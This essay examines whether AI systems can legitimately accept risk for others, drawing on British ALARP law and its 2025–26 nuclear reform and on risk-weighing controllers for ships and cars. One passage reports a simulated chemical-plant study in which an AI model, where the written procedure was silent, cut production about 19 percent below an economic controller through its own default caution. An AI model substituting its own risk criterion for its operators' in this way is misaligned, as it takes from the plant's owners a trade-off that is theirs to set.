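# Can risk acceptance decisions legitimately be delegated to AI systems?

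## What does it mean to delegate a risk acceptance decision?

Risk acceptance is the decision to go ahead with an activity despite the danger that remains after precautions. A surgeon makes such a decision when operating on a frail patient, as does a regulator when licensing a chemical plant, and in both cases most of the danger falls on someone else. Engineers have long built machines to take measurements, sound alarms and stop when a reading passes a fixed limit, but left people to weigh the danger against the benefit. AI systems can now diagnose a fault, compare several responses and act on the result, so people can delegate some of that weighing to them too. Whether they may legitimately do so depends partly on exactly what is delegated.

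### Risk, residual risk and acceptance

In everyday speech, a risk is something bad that may or may not happen. Engineers and legislators need to compare risks, so they combine how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act defines risk this way. The most common method is to multiply likelihood by severity. If severity means the number of people killed, the product is the expected number of deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces this usage in risk analysis to an American reactor safety study of 1975. The Society for Risk Analysis (2018), a professional body, cautions in its glossary that no such figure is the risk itself, and that how useful a figure is depends on the situation.

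Residual risk is the risk that remains once precautions are in place. A plant with relief valves, alarms and trained staff still has some chance of releasing a toxic cloud. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this potential for harm from the damage left after an accident.

Standard risk management separates estimating a risk from accepting it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence in which an organisation first sets its criteria, later estimates likelihood and severity, and only then decides whether the result is acceptable. The International Organization for Standardization defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk", a definition reproduced in the lexicon of the International Association of Drilling Contractors (IADC). The Society for Risk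 Analysis instead calls it an attitude. "Decision" is the more useful term for discussing delegation, because a machine can select a course of action whether or not it has attitudes.

Even a good estimate of a risk can't settle whether to accept it, because people can agree on the numbers and still disagree about what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person will die with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people will. The second option has half the expected deaths (0.0005 rather than 0.001), but many people would choose the first because they think a disaster that kills fifty deserves extra effort to avoid. People may also disagree about fairness. Exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death produces fewer expected deaths than exposing each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01, but it puts nearly all the danger on one person. More data would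 make the estimates more precise without resolving these disagreements.

Estimating a risk also involves value judgments, so it is less separate from deciding whether to accept the risk than the textbook sequence suggests. Suppose it is uncertain whether an aircraft engine has a serious defect. The possible errors are grounding a sound aircraft and flying a defective one, and whoever decides how much evidence is enough also decides which error matters more. An AI system assigned only to estimate the risk may therefore influence the acceptance decision through the standard of proof built into it.

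Official frameworks mostly leave the value judgement open. According to van Lier and colleagues, the AI Act and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework both call for some judgement of what residual risk is tolerable, but neither fully determines how to reach it. British safety law's "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) test also needs someone to apply it.

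### The failed sensor

Suppose an AI controller runs a chemical plant, and one of a reactor's pressure sensors stops giving sensible readings. The other instruments suggest that the reactor is operating normally, but the controller would now have less warning if the pressure rose. It can shut the plant down, which would lose the company production, or keep it running until a technician replaces the sensor, which would slightly increase the risk to staff and people living nearby.

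Stopping is the cautious choice in a simple version of the case, but shutting down a real plant carries its own risks. Alhazmi (2026) notes in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* that process-safety incidents concentrate during startup and shutdown. A driverless train can usually stop safely, but a chemical plant that stops has lost its output and gone through one of its more dangerous phases. This is a large part of why control-room operators still handle such situations.

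The decision about the sensor contains three tasks.

*Setting the criterion* means deciding how much extra risk the plant may run, and for how much benefit. *Judging a case* means using discretion to apply that criterion to this sensor, on this day, with this batch in the reactor. *Carrying out a rule* means following an instruction that leaves no discretion, such as "if a pressure sensor fails, shut down".

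Industry has long delegated carrying out rules to machines. *The Law of Stop (2026)* describes the usual safety system in process plants, called a safety instrumented system, in which sensors, logic and valves bring the plant to a safe state when a measured condition crosses a threshold. The engineers who chose the threshold accepted the risk that remains below it. The system applies their rule reliably but does not accept risk in any meaningful sense. People still have to make sure that nobody tampers with the rule. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the safety controllers.

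Letting an AI system judge individual cases delegates more. Alhazmi placed a general-purpose AI model above the ordinary control loops of a simulated chemical plant. When an alarm sounded, the model could adjust the plant's targets within limits, switch on protective components that engineers had prepared, run an approved procedure, do nothing, or order a shutdown. Over 39 simulated episodes, the best-performing setup always kept the plant inside its hard limits, while the basic control system alone failed in 15. No person approved the individual choices, but people had drawn up the list of permitted actions and written the operating procedure, which in Alhazmi's account sets the balance between safety and economics.

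In the experiment's episodes that threatened a safety limit, the model fed about 19 percent less reactant into the plant than a conventional controller tuned for the plant's economics. Alhazmi attributes this to a default that favours safety margin over output, and suggests adding a clause to restore production once the plant is secure. Without that clause, the model's own tendencies determined how much output to give up for extra margin. The result here was excess caution, but in another case it might not be. Someone who delegates the judging of cases is therefore likely to delegate a little of the criterion too, wherever the written standard doesn't specify what to do.

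Delegating the criterion entirely would let the controller decide how much danger to the neighbours a day's production is worth, which it cannot learn from the plant's instruments. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs? (2025)* draws on administrative law, the law on how public agencies use delegated power, and suggests that an AI could set the thresholds at which a company must examine its systems' risks more thoroughly. But the AI would need clear guidance, and an accountable human might still have to accept or reject the threshold it proposed.

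### Advising, deciding under veto, deciding alone

Any of these tasks can be delegated to an AI system to different degrees. The system may advise the operator that keeping the plant running looks acceptable and leave the decision to them. It may decide subject to veto, so that the plant keeps running unless the operator intervenes. Or it may decide alone, and the operator learns of the decision afterward from the log.

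Recommending an action and executing it are "different responsibilities", as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* puts it, and permission to act directly can remove the chance of prior review. But the formal arrangement may be a poor guide to who decides in practice. An adviser whose advice always prevails is making the decisions. Reviewers need information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. An operator who approves two hundred recommendations a shift without reading them is a decision-maker in little more than title.

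An AI system can decide alone within a very narrow range. In *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), AI agents responded to faults in another simulated plant without an operator's approval, though software checked their proposals in most versions of the experiment. The agents could not bypass the plant's separate protective logic, which would still trip the process whatever they chose. Knowing that a machine "decides alone" is therefore of limited use without knowing which task it performs and what it cannot control.

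### Before operation and during it

Most formal risk acceptance happens at design time, before a system operates. Microsoft's safety framework for advanced AI models, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)*, is typical. Executive officers or their delegates receive a recommendation arguing, among other things, that a model's benefits outweigh any residual risk, and they make the final decision on deployment. They accept the risk of the whole system, and they have documents to consult and time to ask questions. The system makes run-time decisions while it operates, as the controller does when the sensor fails.

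A decision made at design time can cover events at run time. Suppose a company's managers decide that a plant may run for one shift with a single pressure sensor out of service. If a sensor fails and the controller keeps the plant running for that shift, it is applying the managers' rule, and they have accepted the risk. As *Toward a Science of Intent (2026)* puts it, institutions already delegate "by ratifying rules rather than every individual action".

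The problem arises when something happens that the managers did not foresee. *Accountable partial understanding (2026)* describes how an executive may accept a risk in summary form, which an operator later encounters as an ambiguous state of the system. Suppose the sensor is drifting but has not failed outright, and a second sensor is away for calibration. A person in the control room would have to decide whether the managers' permission covers this situation, and might call someone. An AI controller with authority to act would also have to decide, and it would then be judging whether a risk is acceptable, whatever its designers intended to delegate.

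### Three senses of "legitimately"

People who ask whether a machine may legitimately accept a risk can mean at least three things.

They may mean *permitted by law*. If the plant's licence requires a named manager to approve operation with a failed sensor, a controller that approves it breaches the licence, however good the reasons for doing so.

They may mean *answerable to someone*, so that a decision is legitimate only if some person or body must explain it afterwards and can suffer consequences for it. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle (2026)* observes that AI agents, unlike members of an organisation, cannot currently bear legal liability or suffer damage to their reputation. Douglas and colleagues go further, holding that whoever decides about a risk must be a moral agent, meaning someone able to reason ethically and act on that reasoning. They assume that AI systems are not moral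 agents, and acknowledge that this is open to dispute. If the assumption holds, responsibility for what the controller does has to rest with developers, users or other people around it.

Or they may mean *rightful towards those exposed*. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems (2025)* borrows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk, which a person takes by deciding, and danger, which the people affected by the decision face. The plant's owners take a risk, while the families beyond the fence face a danger and may get nothing for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that everyone has a provisional moral right not to have risk imposed on them by others, but that this right must often give way, since otherwise nobody could drive a car through a town. It is hard to say when it gives way, and political philosophers disagree about who is entitled to settle that. Van Lier and colleagues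 add that acceptance by a company, a market or even a majority does not show that a risk is ethically acceptable, because the people who bear it may have lacked information or any real alternative.

One of these senses can easily apply without another. For example, the law may permit a risk that the neighbours have good reason to resent, or a company may be fully accountable for a risk it had no right to impose.

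Accuracy is also separate from legitimacy. Suppose the controller keeps the plant running, its estimate of the danger was correct, and the technician replaces the sensor without incident. If the licence required a shutdown, nobody will answer for the choice, and the neighbours bore the risk without sharing in the profit, then the decision was correct but lacked legitimacy in every sense. The same would be true if a stranger had walked into the control room and happened to make the right decision.

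### Two opposed views

One view holds that only an accountable human may accept risk on behalf of others. Wang and Liu (2026) defend a version of this view for software in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, arguing that AI agents may write changes and gather evidence, but that this work gives them no authority to accept the residual risk of release. In its strongest form, the argument is that accepting a risk for other people involves committing to answer to them, and that a machine cannot make that commitment, however well it calculates the risk. If a machine accepts the risk, then, nobody has taken responsibility for exposing those people to it.

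The opposing view is that some hazards develop too quickly to wait for a human decision. If harm will arrive in seconds, a rule that reserves the decision for a human only delays the response, and whoever wrote the rule has accepted the deaths that occur during the delay. On this view, insisting on a human decision when a machine would decide better in the time available leads to more deaths. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory (2025)* takes a moderate form of this position, in which AI agents should keep highly time-constrained local decisions, such as evasive manoeuvres, and humans should keep decisions with significant or irreversible safety risks. This division gives no clear answer when a decision fits both categories, as an evasive manoeuvre at speed may well do.

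The failed sensor example, as described so far, favours the first view because there is time to telephone a manager. If the pressure starts to climb, the second view becomes stronger. Even then, a defender of human acceptance can allow a machine to act instantly under a rule that people approved beforehand, because those people accepted the risk and can answer for it. The two sides then disagree only about cases that no rule settled in advance and no person can decide in time.

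## When is a risk as low as reasonably practicable?

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means weighing the remaining danger against the cost of reducing it further. The usual wording in Acts of Parliament is "so far as is reasonably practicable", but the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator for most British workplaces, treats the two phrases as interchangeable. A computer could do some of the weighing of danger against cost, but the rest depends on a judgement that neither the courts nor HSE has reduced to a formula.

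### The coal mine and the 1974 Act

The classic definition of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after part of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner. The Coal Board argued that propping up all its roadways would cost too much. The court wanted a narrower comparison, between a particular danger and the effort of dealing with it.

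HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's own staff, quotes the key passage, which says that the mine owner must weigh "the quantum of risk" against the sacrifice of money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave the precaution out only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

Under *Edwards*, a precaution that costs £1.10 and provides £1 of safety is compulsory, because ten pence is not a gross excess. The same precaution would fail an ordinary cost-benefit comparison. The duty holder, the person or organisation with the legal duty to control the risk, must take it unless there is a strong enough reason not to. HSE gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion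 that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 built its general duties around the same phrase. Employers owe those duties to their staff and to others whom the work may endanger, such as families living near the chemical plant. Section 40 of the Act reverses the usual burden of proof, so an employer on trial must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees Britain's nuclear sites, notes that nobody needs to have been hurt, because a reasonably foreseeable possibility of harm is enough. ONR also disregards whether a duty holder can afford a precaution.

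If a company leaves out a precaution because an AI system advises that it costs too much, the duty stays with the company, which would bear the burden of proving in court that the advice was right. It would need evidence about the risk, the cost and the reasoning that connected them, and a recommendation without it would be of little help.

### Three bands of risk

In the 1980s Sir Frank Layfield led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, and recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from such stations was tolerable. HSE did so, and in 2001 its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the approach to every industry. The document sorts risks into three bands by a person's chance of being killed in a given year.

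| Band | Workers | Members of the public | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity must stop or become safer, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million | The activity may continue if the risk is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 1 million | The duty still applies, but regulators rarely press for more |

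HSE offers these figures as guidelines. Another of its guidelines treats an accident that would kill fifty or more people as intolerable if its yearly chance exceeds 1 in 5,000. This is one official answer to the earlier question of whether fifty deaths at once deserve extra effort to avoid.

The bands also reflect the benefits of an activity, which the ALARP test mostly leaves out. People tolerate the risk from a power station because they want electricity, but an operator deciding whether to add a filter compares the filter's cost with the risk it removes. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), which the government commissioned to find ways of building nuclear projects faster, points out that the government can count the carbon emissions a reactor would avoid when deciding how much nuclear risk is tolerable, but a regulator cannot count them when ruling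 on a particular precaution. Drawing the bands therefore means setting the criterion, which a public body has done in advance for every duty holder.

### Good practice comes first

Most ALARP decisions involve no arithmetic. HSE first asks whether the duty holder follows relevant good practice, meaning the standards HSE has recognised as satisfying the law for that kind of case. HSE chooses these standards in discussion with employers, trade unions, suppliers and others. A duty holder who wants to do something different must show that the alternative controls the risk at least as well.

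If a few companies adopt a stricter standard than good practice requires, the others do not have to follow. HSE also accepts that it may not be reasonably practicable to bring old equipment up to modern standards. When a situation is too complex or too new for any recognised practice to cover, the duty holder has to compare the risk with the sacrifice directly. A company that puts an AI controller in charge of a plant is likely to be in this position, since the technology is too recent for much settled practice to exist.

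Software could do much of the routine checking. Comparing a plant's relief valves with a published standard is close to following a rule. Deciding whether the standard suits the plant takes judgement, and people get it wrong. The Taskforce reports that when Hitachi-GE submitted a boiling water reactor for British approval, some inspectors objected to the position of its spent fuel pool. They cited as good practice a 30-centimetre limit on lifting fuel at Sizewell B, a reactor of a fundamentally different design. One suggested remedy needed a ramp structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense. The Taskforce wanted lighter regulation and chose examples that supported its case, but an AI system that looked up the nearest precedent and applied it could easily make the same mistake.

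### The test as arithmetic

Where good practice runs out and the stakes are high, the duty holder may turn to cost-benefit analysis, which expresses both the risk and the sacrifice in money. A duty holder may then leave out a measure only if

**cost > disproportion factor × benefit**

The disproportion factor is the number of times by which the cost may exceed the safety benefit before the excess counts as gross. For a measure that prevents deaths, the benefit is

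**deaths per accident × reduction in yearly chance × years of use × value of preventing a fatality**

The value of preventing a fatality is the sum that official analysis uses for avoiding one statistical death. In Britain it is currently about £2 million. The Taskforce implies this figure in its criticism of a £100 million railway tunnel built to protect 300 bats, where it describes the cost of more than £300,000 per bat as a sixth of the Treasury's value for a human life.

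Suppose the owners of the chemical plant are considering a backup shutdown system. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would kill two workers. The backup would halve that chance, a reduction of 0.0005, and last 20 years. The benefit is 2 × 0.0005 × 20 × £2 million, or £40,000.

The usual factors come from HSE's evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry. In its principles for cost-benefit analysis, HSE reports that its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. With a factor of 3, the owners must install the backup unless it costs more than £120,000, so they would have to buy a £100,000 system but could refuse a £200,000 one. If the accident threatened two members of the public instead, the owners could refuse both systems with a factor of 2, but would have to buy even the £200,000 one with a factor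 of 10.

This calculation ignores discounting, which gives less weight to costs and benefits that arrive later and can change the answer. HSE applies an effective rate of 1.5 percent a year to safety benefits because it expects the value of preventing a fatality to rise with living standards. At that rate the benefit falls to about £34,000, and the £100,000 system remains compulsory by a narrow margin. At the Treasury's standard rate of 3.5 percent, the benefit is about £28,000, and the owners could leave the system out.

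HSE subtracts benefits unrelated to health and safety from the cost of the measure. If the accident would also destroy £10 million of equipment, the backup would save an average of £5,000 a year, or £100,000 over its life. Its net cost would then fall from £200,000 to £100,000, and the owners would have to install it. HSE advises duty holders to vary their assumptions and check whether the conclusion still holds, especially when they are using the analysis to justify doing nothing.

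### Why HSE has no algorithm for "gross"

A program could do this arithmetic instantly if it were given the disproportion factor. But HSE says that it has not formulated an algorithm for deciding when disproportion becomes gross, and that the judgement must be made "on a case by case basis". The courts have not given authoritative guidance on what to take into account either.

HSE's principle is that greater risks justify a larger factor, but it takes some care to apply. If the same two workers were always on duty at the chemical plant, each would face a 1 in 1,000 chance of death every year, which is the edge of the unacceptable band. If four crews shared the work equally, each worker's risk would be 1 in 4,000. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases, so the benefit of the backup is still £40,000, but the argument for a high factor is stronger when two people bear all the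 risk.

HSE does not let a duty holder rely on a cost-benefit analysis alone to argue that a risk is ALARP, or use one to undercut established good practice. For major hazards, HSE's staff may also need to consider how the public feels about the risk.

HSE's statement rules out a fixed procedure that gives the right answer in every case, but it does not imply that no machine can apply the test. An AI model can read a safety report, compare it with earlier cases and argue for a factor of 5 without following such a procedure, much as an inspector would. How well it would argue, and whether it could do so while a plant is running, are separate questions.

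Raising the factor from 3 to 10 in the example increases the most that the owners must spend from £120,000 to £400,000. No measurement of the plant could show which figure is right, because that depends on how strongly the law should favour the people in danger over the people paying. If the owners let an AI system choose the factor, they are letting it set part of the criterion.

### Does the law really say "gross"?

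Lawyers disagree about whether the disproportion has to be gross. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), the Supreme Court considered claims under the Factories Act 1961 that noise in knitwear factories had damaged workers' hearing. That Act used the same phrase, "reasonably practicable", as the 1974 Act. Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording", since the statute required employers only to show that they had done everything reasonably practicable. The Taskforce found that some people regard his comment as binding and others do not. HSE's guidance, last updated in 2023, keeps the word "gross".

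There is a reasonable case for keeping it. The people exposed to a risk seldom share in the money saved by leaving out a precaution, and it is easy to underestimate the chance of a rare accident. A margin in favour of safety offers some protection against both problems. However, the Taskforce points out that other countries do not use the concept, and argues that British practice has led to heavy spending for negligible gains in safety.

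If "reasonably practicable" meant only that the cost must not exceed the benefit, the factor would be 1, and the owners of the chemical plant could refuse any backup costing more than £40,000, including the £100,000 system that is now compulsory. A machine programmed with the *Edwards* test and one programmed with this reading of *Baker* would give opposite advice about that system, even if both calculated correctly.

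### The reform of 2025 and 2026

The Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, reported in November 2025 that ALARP had become a "ratchet" in the nuclear industry, pushing risks ever lower regardless of cost. Its main example was ONR's benchmark for the radiation dose to people outside a nuclear site. ONR starts from the broadly acceptable risk of 1 in 1 million a year. Under the standard model of radiation harm, each sievert, the unit of radiation dose, adds a 5 percent risk of death. Dividing 0.000001 by 0.05 gives a benchmark of 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts, a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08.

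ONR meant the benchmark to show inspectors when further scrutiny was no longer worth their time. According to the Taskforce, inspectors and companies came to treat it as a target. The Taskforce recommended that the government, rather than regulators, define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector, because this is "a judgement about how society values the benefits and risks". Under its proposal, risks in the broadly acceptable band would count as ALARP unless there were strong and compelling reasons to the contrary. The Taskforce also wanted new regulations to replace the gross disproportion test with a test of what is proportionate.

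The UK government accepted all the recommendations, but its plan differed from this one. In *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), ministers promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which suggests keeping the concept. They also promised to consult by the summer, avoid reducing protection for workers and the public, and finalise any changes before the end of 2026. They announced an independent expert panel, due to report by June 2026, to examine how the nuclear industry applies the three bands. The panel could not alter HSE's general framework or the legal limits on radiation doses.

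The panel appears not to have reported. At the end of September, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) relayed an assessment by the think tank Centre for British Progress that the promised clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days late. Only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations had progressed significantly. A separate panel that monitors the reforms has met (ONR, *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel*, 2026), but its task is to keep the programme on schedule.

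Legislation is not much further along. The King's Speech of May 2026 announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill, but two months later *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, noted that very little was known about its contents. The definition itself would probably come in regulations under the 1974 Act, though the barristers think the Bill may need to provide the power to make them. They add that a new test could affect every high-hazard industry under the Act. In late November, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) reported that the government still intended to finish the overhaul by the end of 2027. For now, duty holders have to work with *Edwards*, *Baker* and HSE's guidance.

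Despite the delay, there is still an argument about who should set the criterion. In March the then Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, asked regulators and companies to consider whether "the location or mandate" of those who judge acceptable risk should change, and warned that delay carries risks of its own. In November ONR's chief executive signed a joint letter with the heads of nuclear companies calling for urgent reform. *Former nuclear chief inspector 'uncomfortable' with letter sent to chancellor from regulator* (Pashby, 2026) quotes Sam Harbison, who once held the equivalent post at HSE and objects to the letter. Harbison believes that a regulator cannot share a purpose with the industry it regulates, and that the letter weakens the separation between promoting nuclear power and regulating it. Moving a judgement about acceptable risk from one group of people to another is therefore contentious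 even without AI.

### Would a statutory definition make the test easier to automate?

Of the definitions ministers could choose, the easiest to automate would be a number, such as a fixed factor of 3 for risks to workers. Software could then apply the formula without discretion, and the people who chose the number would have set the criterion. But the result would still depend on the estimates used in the formula. If the owners of the chemical plant estimated the yearly chance of the accident at 1 in 1,500 instead of 1 in 1,000, the most they would have to spend would fall from £120,000 to £80,000, so they would not have to buy the £100,000 backup. For rare accidents, the evidence may not be good enough to show which estimate is correct.

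The Taskforce instead proposed a test based on a list of factors: the nature of the hazard, its likelihood, the scale of the possible harm, the cost and difficulty of the measure, any relevant official guidance, and whether the measure might prevent "a desirable activity". An AI system could use the list as a checklist, and a court could see whether the system had skipped anything. But the factors have no set weights, and somebody has to decide which activities are desirable. This test would probably be harder to turn into a formula than the present one.

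The proposal to treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP looks more promising, because a program can easily compare an estimate with 1 in 1 million. But it would have to compare each person's total risk rather than the risk from each hazard. Suppose a plant has a hundred hazards, each giving the same neighbour a 0.9 in 1 million chance of death a year. Each passes when the program checks it alone. Together they give that neighbour a risk of about 1 in 11,000 a year, close to the limit HSE considers tolerable for the public. A person, or a system with discretion, would still have to recognise compelling reasons to depart from the rule.

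Drafting would also need to be more exact. The government's response describes the existing law as requiring measures provided that the benefit is not "grossly disproportionate" to the cost. Read literally, this is backwards, since it would excuse a duty holder from taking a cheap precaution that saved many lives. Human readers know what ministers meant, but a program that applied the sentence literally would leave out the best precautions first.

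Automating the test is also somewhat at odds with the purpose of the reform. The Taskforce complained that people were applying numbers rigidly, such as the 0.02 millisievert benchmark, and had stopped asking whether the result made sense. A definition precise enough for a machine to apply without judgement could bring back the same rigidity, even if the new numbers were more generous.

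## Can a machine weigh risk against cost during operation?

HSE has no formula for deciding when a precaution costs too much, but a controller choosing between full and reduced speed in fog needs some way to compare the danger with the delay. Engineers have published several methods for ships and cars, and the arithmetic is simple enough for a computer to repeat every second. The inputs are the harder problem, because people have to choose some of them and others are very hard to check.

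### A ship in fog

A controller that weighs risk during operation repeats a cycle. It reads its sensors, estimates how likely each harm is under each available action, assigns values to the harms and costs, and takes the action with the best total.

Suppose an autonomous cargo ship with ten people aboard is crossing a busy channel in fog. About once every 100 hours it meets another vessel on a collision course. At full speed it fails to avoid 2.5 in every 10,000 of these vessels, and at reduced speed 1 in 10,000. The hourly chance of a collision is therefore 2.5 in a million at full speed and 1 in a million at reduced speed, so slowing down cuts it by 1.5 in a million. If a collision would kill everyone aboard, and the value of preventing a fatality is £2 million, slowing down is worth

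**10 deaths × 0.0000015 × £2 million = £30 an hour**

The delay costs the ship's owner £60 an hour. Whether the ship should slow down depends on the disproportion factor.

| Assumptions | Safety benefit per hour | Most the owner must spend | Cost of delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cost-benefit | £30 | £30 | £60 | Keep speed |
| Disproportion factor of 3 | £30 | £90 | £60 | Slow down |
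| Factor of 3, but the true risk reduction is a third of the estimate | £10 | £30 | £60 | Keep speed |

The decision changes at a factor of 2, so it depends on the factor somebody chose. With a factor of 3, the decision also changes if the true risk reduction is below 1 in a million, so overestimating it by half is enough to produce the wrong answer.

### A risk model inside the ship's controller

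An ordinary autopilot holds a course and speed, and the crew judge whether these are safe. *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships*, by Utne, Rokseth and colleagues, outlined a framework for "online" risk models, which are updated by software while the ship is sailing. In *Supervisory risk control of autonomous surface ships*, Johansen and Utne (2022) then put such a model inside a controller.

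Their method starts with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts work out how a control action could become dangerous. Keeping full speed, for example, is dangerous if the radar is faulty. The analysts use the results to build a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each effect has a probability that depends on its causes. When a sensor reports a change, the software recalculates every probability that depends on it.

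In the fog example, suppose the radar has a 10 percent chance of being degraded. With a healthy radar, the hourly chance of a collision is 1 in a million at full speed and 0.5 in a million at reduced speed. With a degraded radar, the figures are 16 and 5.5 in a million. Weighting these by the chance of each radar condition gives the 2.5 and 1 in a million used above. If a self-test shows that the radar is healthy, slowing down is worth only £10 an hour, and the ship should keep its speed even with a factor of 3. If the test shows a fault, slowing down is worth £210 an hour, and the ship should slow down even under plain cost-benefit analysis. A fixed rule written before the voyage would have to allow for both cases, whereas the online model can respond to the radar's actual condition.

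Johansen and Utne's controller considers both risk and operating cost. In their case study, it could change which machinery was running, the ship's control mode and its target speed. *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships* (Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues, 2023) combined the network with electronic navigational charts and presented a method for verifying the resulting system. The equipment maker Kongsberg Maritime and the ship classification society DNV both take part in *ORCAS*, a project at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) that develops this kind of risk control.

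STPA identifies dangerous situations but doesn't supply their probabilities, so engineers have to get these from accident records, tests or expert judgement. *Risk-based supervisory control for autonomous ship navigation* (2023) proposes a way to turn qualitative risk analysis into a numerical problem that a controller can solve. Humans would still supervise the ship, perhaps from a remote control centre.

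### A car that distributes risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner for self-driving cars. It generates many possible paths, calculates the risk that each path poses to every road user, follows the best one and plans again at the next time step. The formula is

**risk = probability of collision × harm**

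Harm is scored from 0 (nobody is hurt) to 1 (the worst possible injury). A neural network predicts where other road users will go, and the planner uses the prediction to estimate the probability of hitting them.

To estimate harm, the planner calculates how much a collision would change each party's velocity. If a car hits something stationary, the change for the object it hits is

**car's speed × car's mass ÷ combined mass**

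When a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 30 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 29 km/h and the car's by about 1.4 km/h. A curve fitted to American crash records converts the change in speed, together with the area of impact, into a harm score. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left out age and gender, and declined to rank death against a lifelong injury.

The planner then applies a "maximum acceptable risk". For example, it stays behind a cyclist if overtaking would exceed this limit. For each path within the limit, it adds up penalties for risk, discomfort and lost time, and it takes the path with the lowest total. If no path is within the limit, it ignores comfort and time and takes the path with the lowest risk penalty.

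The planner's risk cost combines four principles: keep the average risk low, share risk equally, avoid the worst possible injury even if it is unlikely, and give less weight to the risk to people responsible for the danger, such as a driver breaking traffic rules.

These principles can conflict. Suppose one path gives the car's passenger a risk of 0.001 and a cyclist a risk of 0.005, while another gives both of them 0.0035. The first path has the lower average, 0.003, but a gap of 0.004 between the two people. If the planner scores each path by adding the average and the gap with equal weight, the first path scores 0.007 and the second 0.0035, so the car takes the second. It would take the first only if the gap had less than an eighth of the weight of the average.

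Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios against a "selfish" planner, which considered only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but exposed others to considerably less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The harm in simulated accidents mostly followed the same pattern, except that the ethical and selfish planners did similar amounts of harm to pedestrians and cyclists. The researchers attribute this partly to the small number of accidents. They could not test the responsibility principle because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

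The test weighted every principle equally, but only as an example. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the final weights and the maximum acceptable risk to a "social consensus" among road users. No such consensus exists yet, so in practice the choice would fall to whoever configured the car. The weights imply a trade-off between danger and delay, even though the formula puts no price on a life. If a manufacturer doubled the weight on lost time, the car would take more risks to arrive sooner.

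Some more recent designs do not express the trade-off as a weighted sum. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) assesses a car's path against human reasons. Alhazmi's chemical plant experiment used a written operating procedure, which is easier for people to read than a set of weights but left gaps that the model filled with its own defaults.

### Does the ALARP test fit?

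Like HSE, Geisslinger's planner sets an upper limit on risk and allows trade-offs below it. But HSE's limits apply to a person's risk over a whole year, while these controllers calculate risk for one manoeuvre or a short stretch of a voyage.

Suppose the same ten people spend 500 hours a year in the foggy channel. At full speed, each has a 1 in 800 chance per year of dying in a collision, which is above HSE's guideline limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers. At reduced speed, the chance is 1 in 2,000. By HSE's guidelines, the ship should slow down even if the delay costs far more than £60 an hour. The controller can't detect this from the hourly calculation alone and would need a running total of each person's exposure. Small risks can also add up across a fleet.

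The two kinds of decision also differ in how much time they allow. Companies usually apply the ALARP test when they choose equipment or write procedures, and can spend months gathering evidence and varying their assumptions. A controller that recalculates its speed every few seconds can record its inputs, but nobody can review each choice before it acts.

One solution is to apply the test to the controller as a whole. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) advises companies to compare the benefits and risks of an AI system with the alternatives over its lifetime, "not just at an isolated point in time". The shipowner would then have to show that installing the controller reduced risk as far as reasonably practicable, and its hourly calculations would be part of the evidence. People would still make the ALARP decision, at design time. But the owner would have to establish in advance how the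 controller was likely to behave, which is difficult for an AI system.

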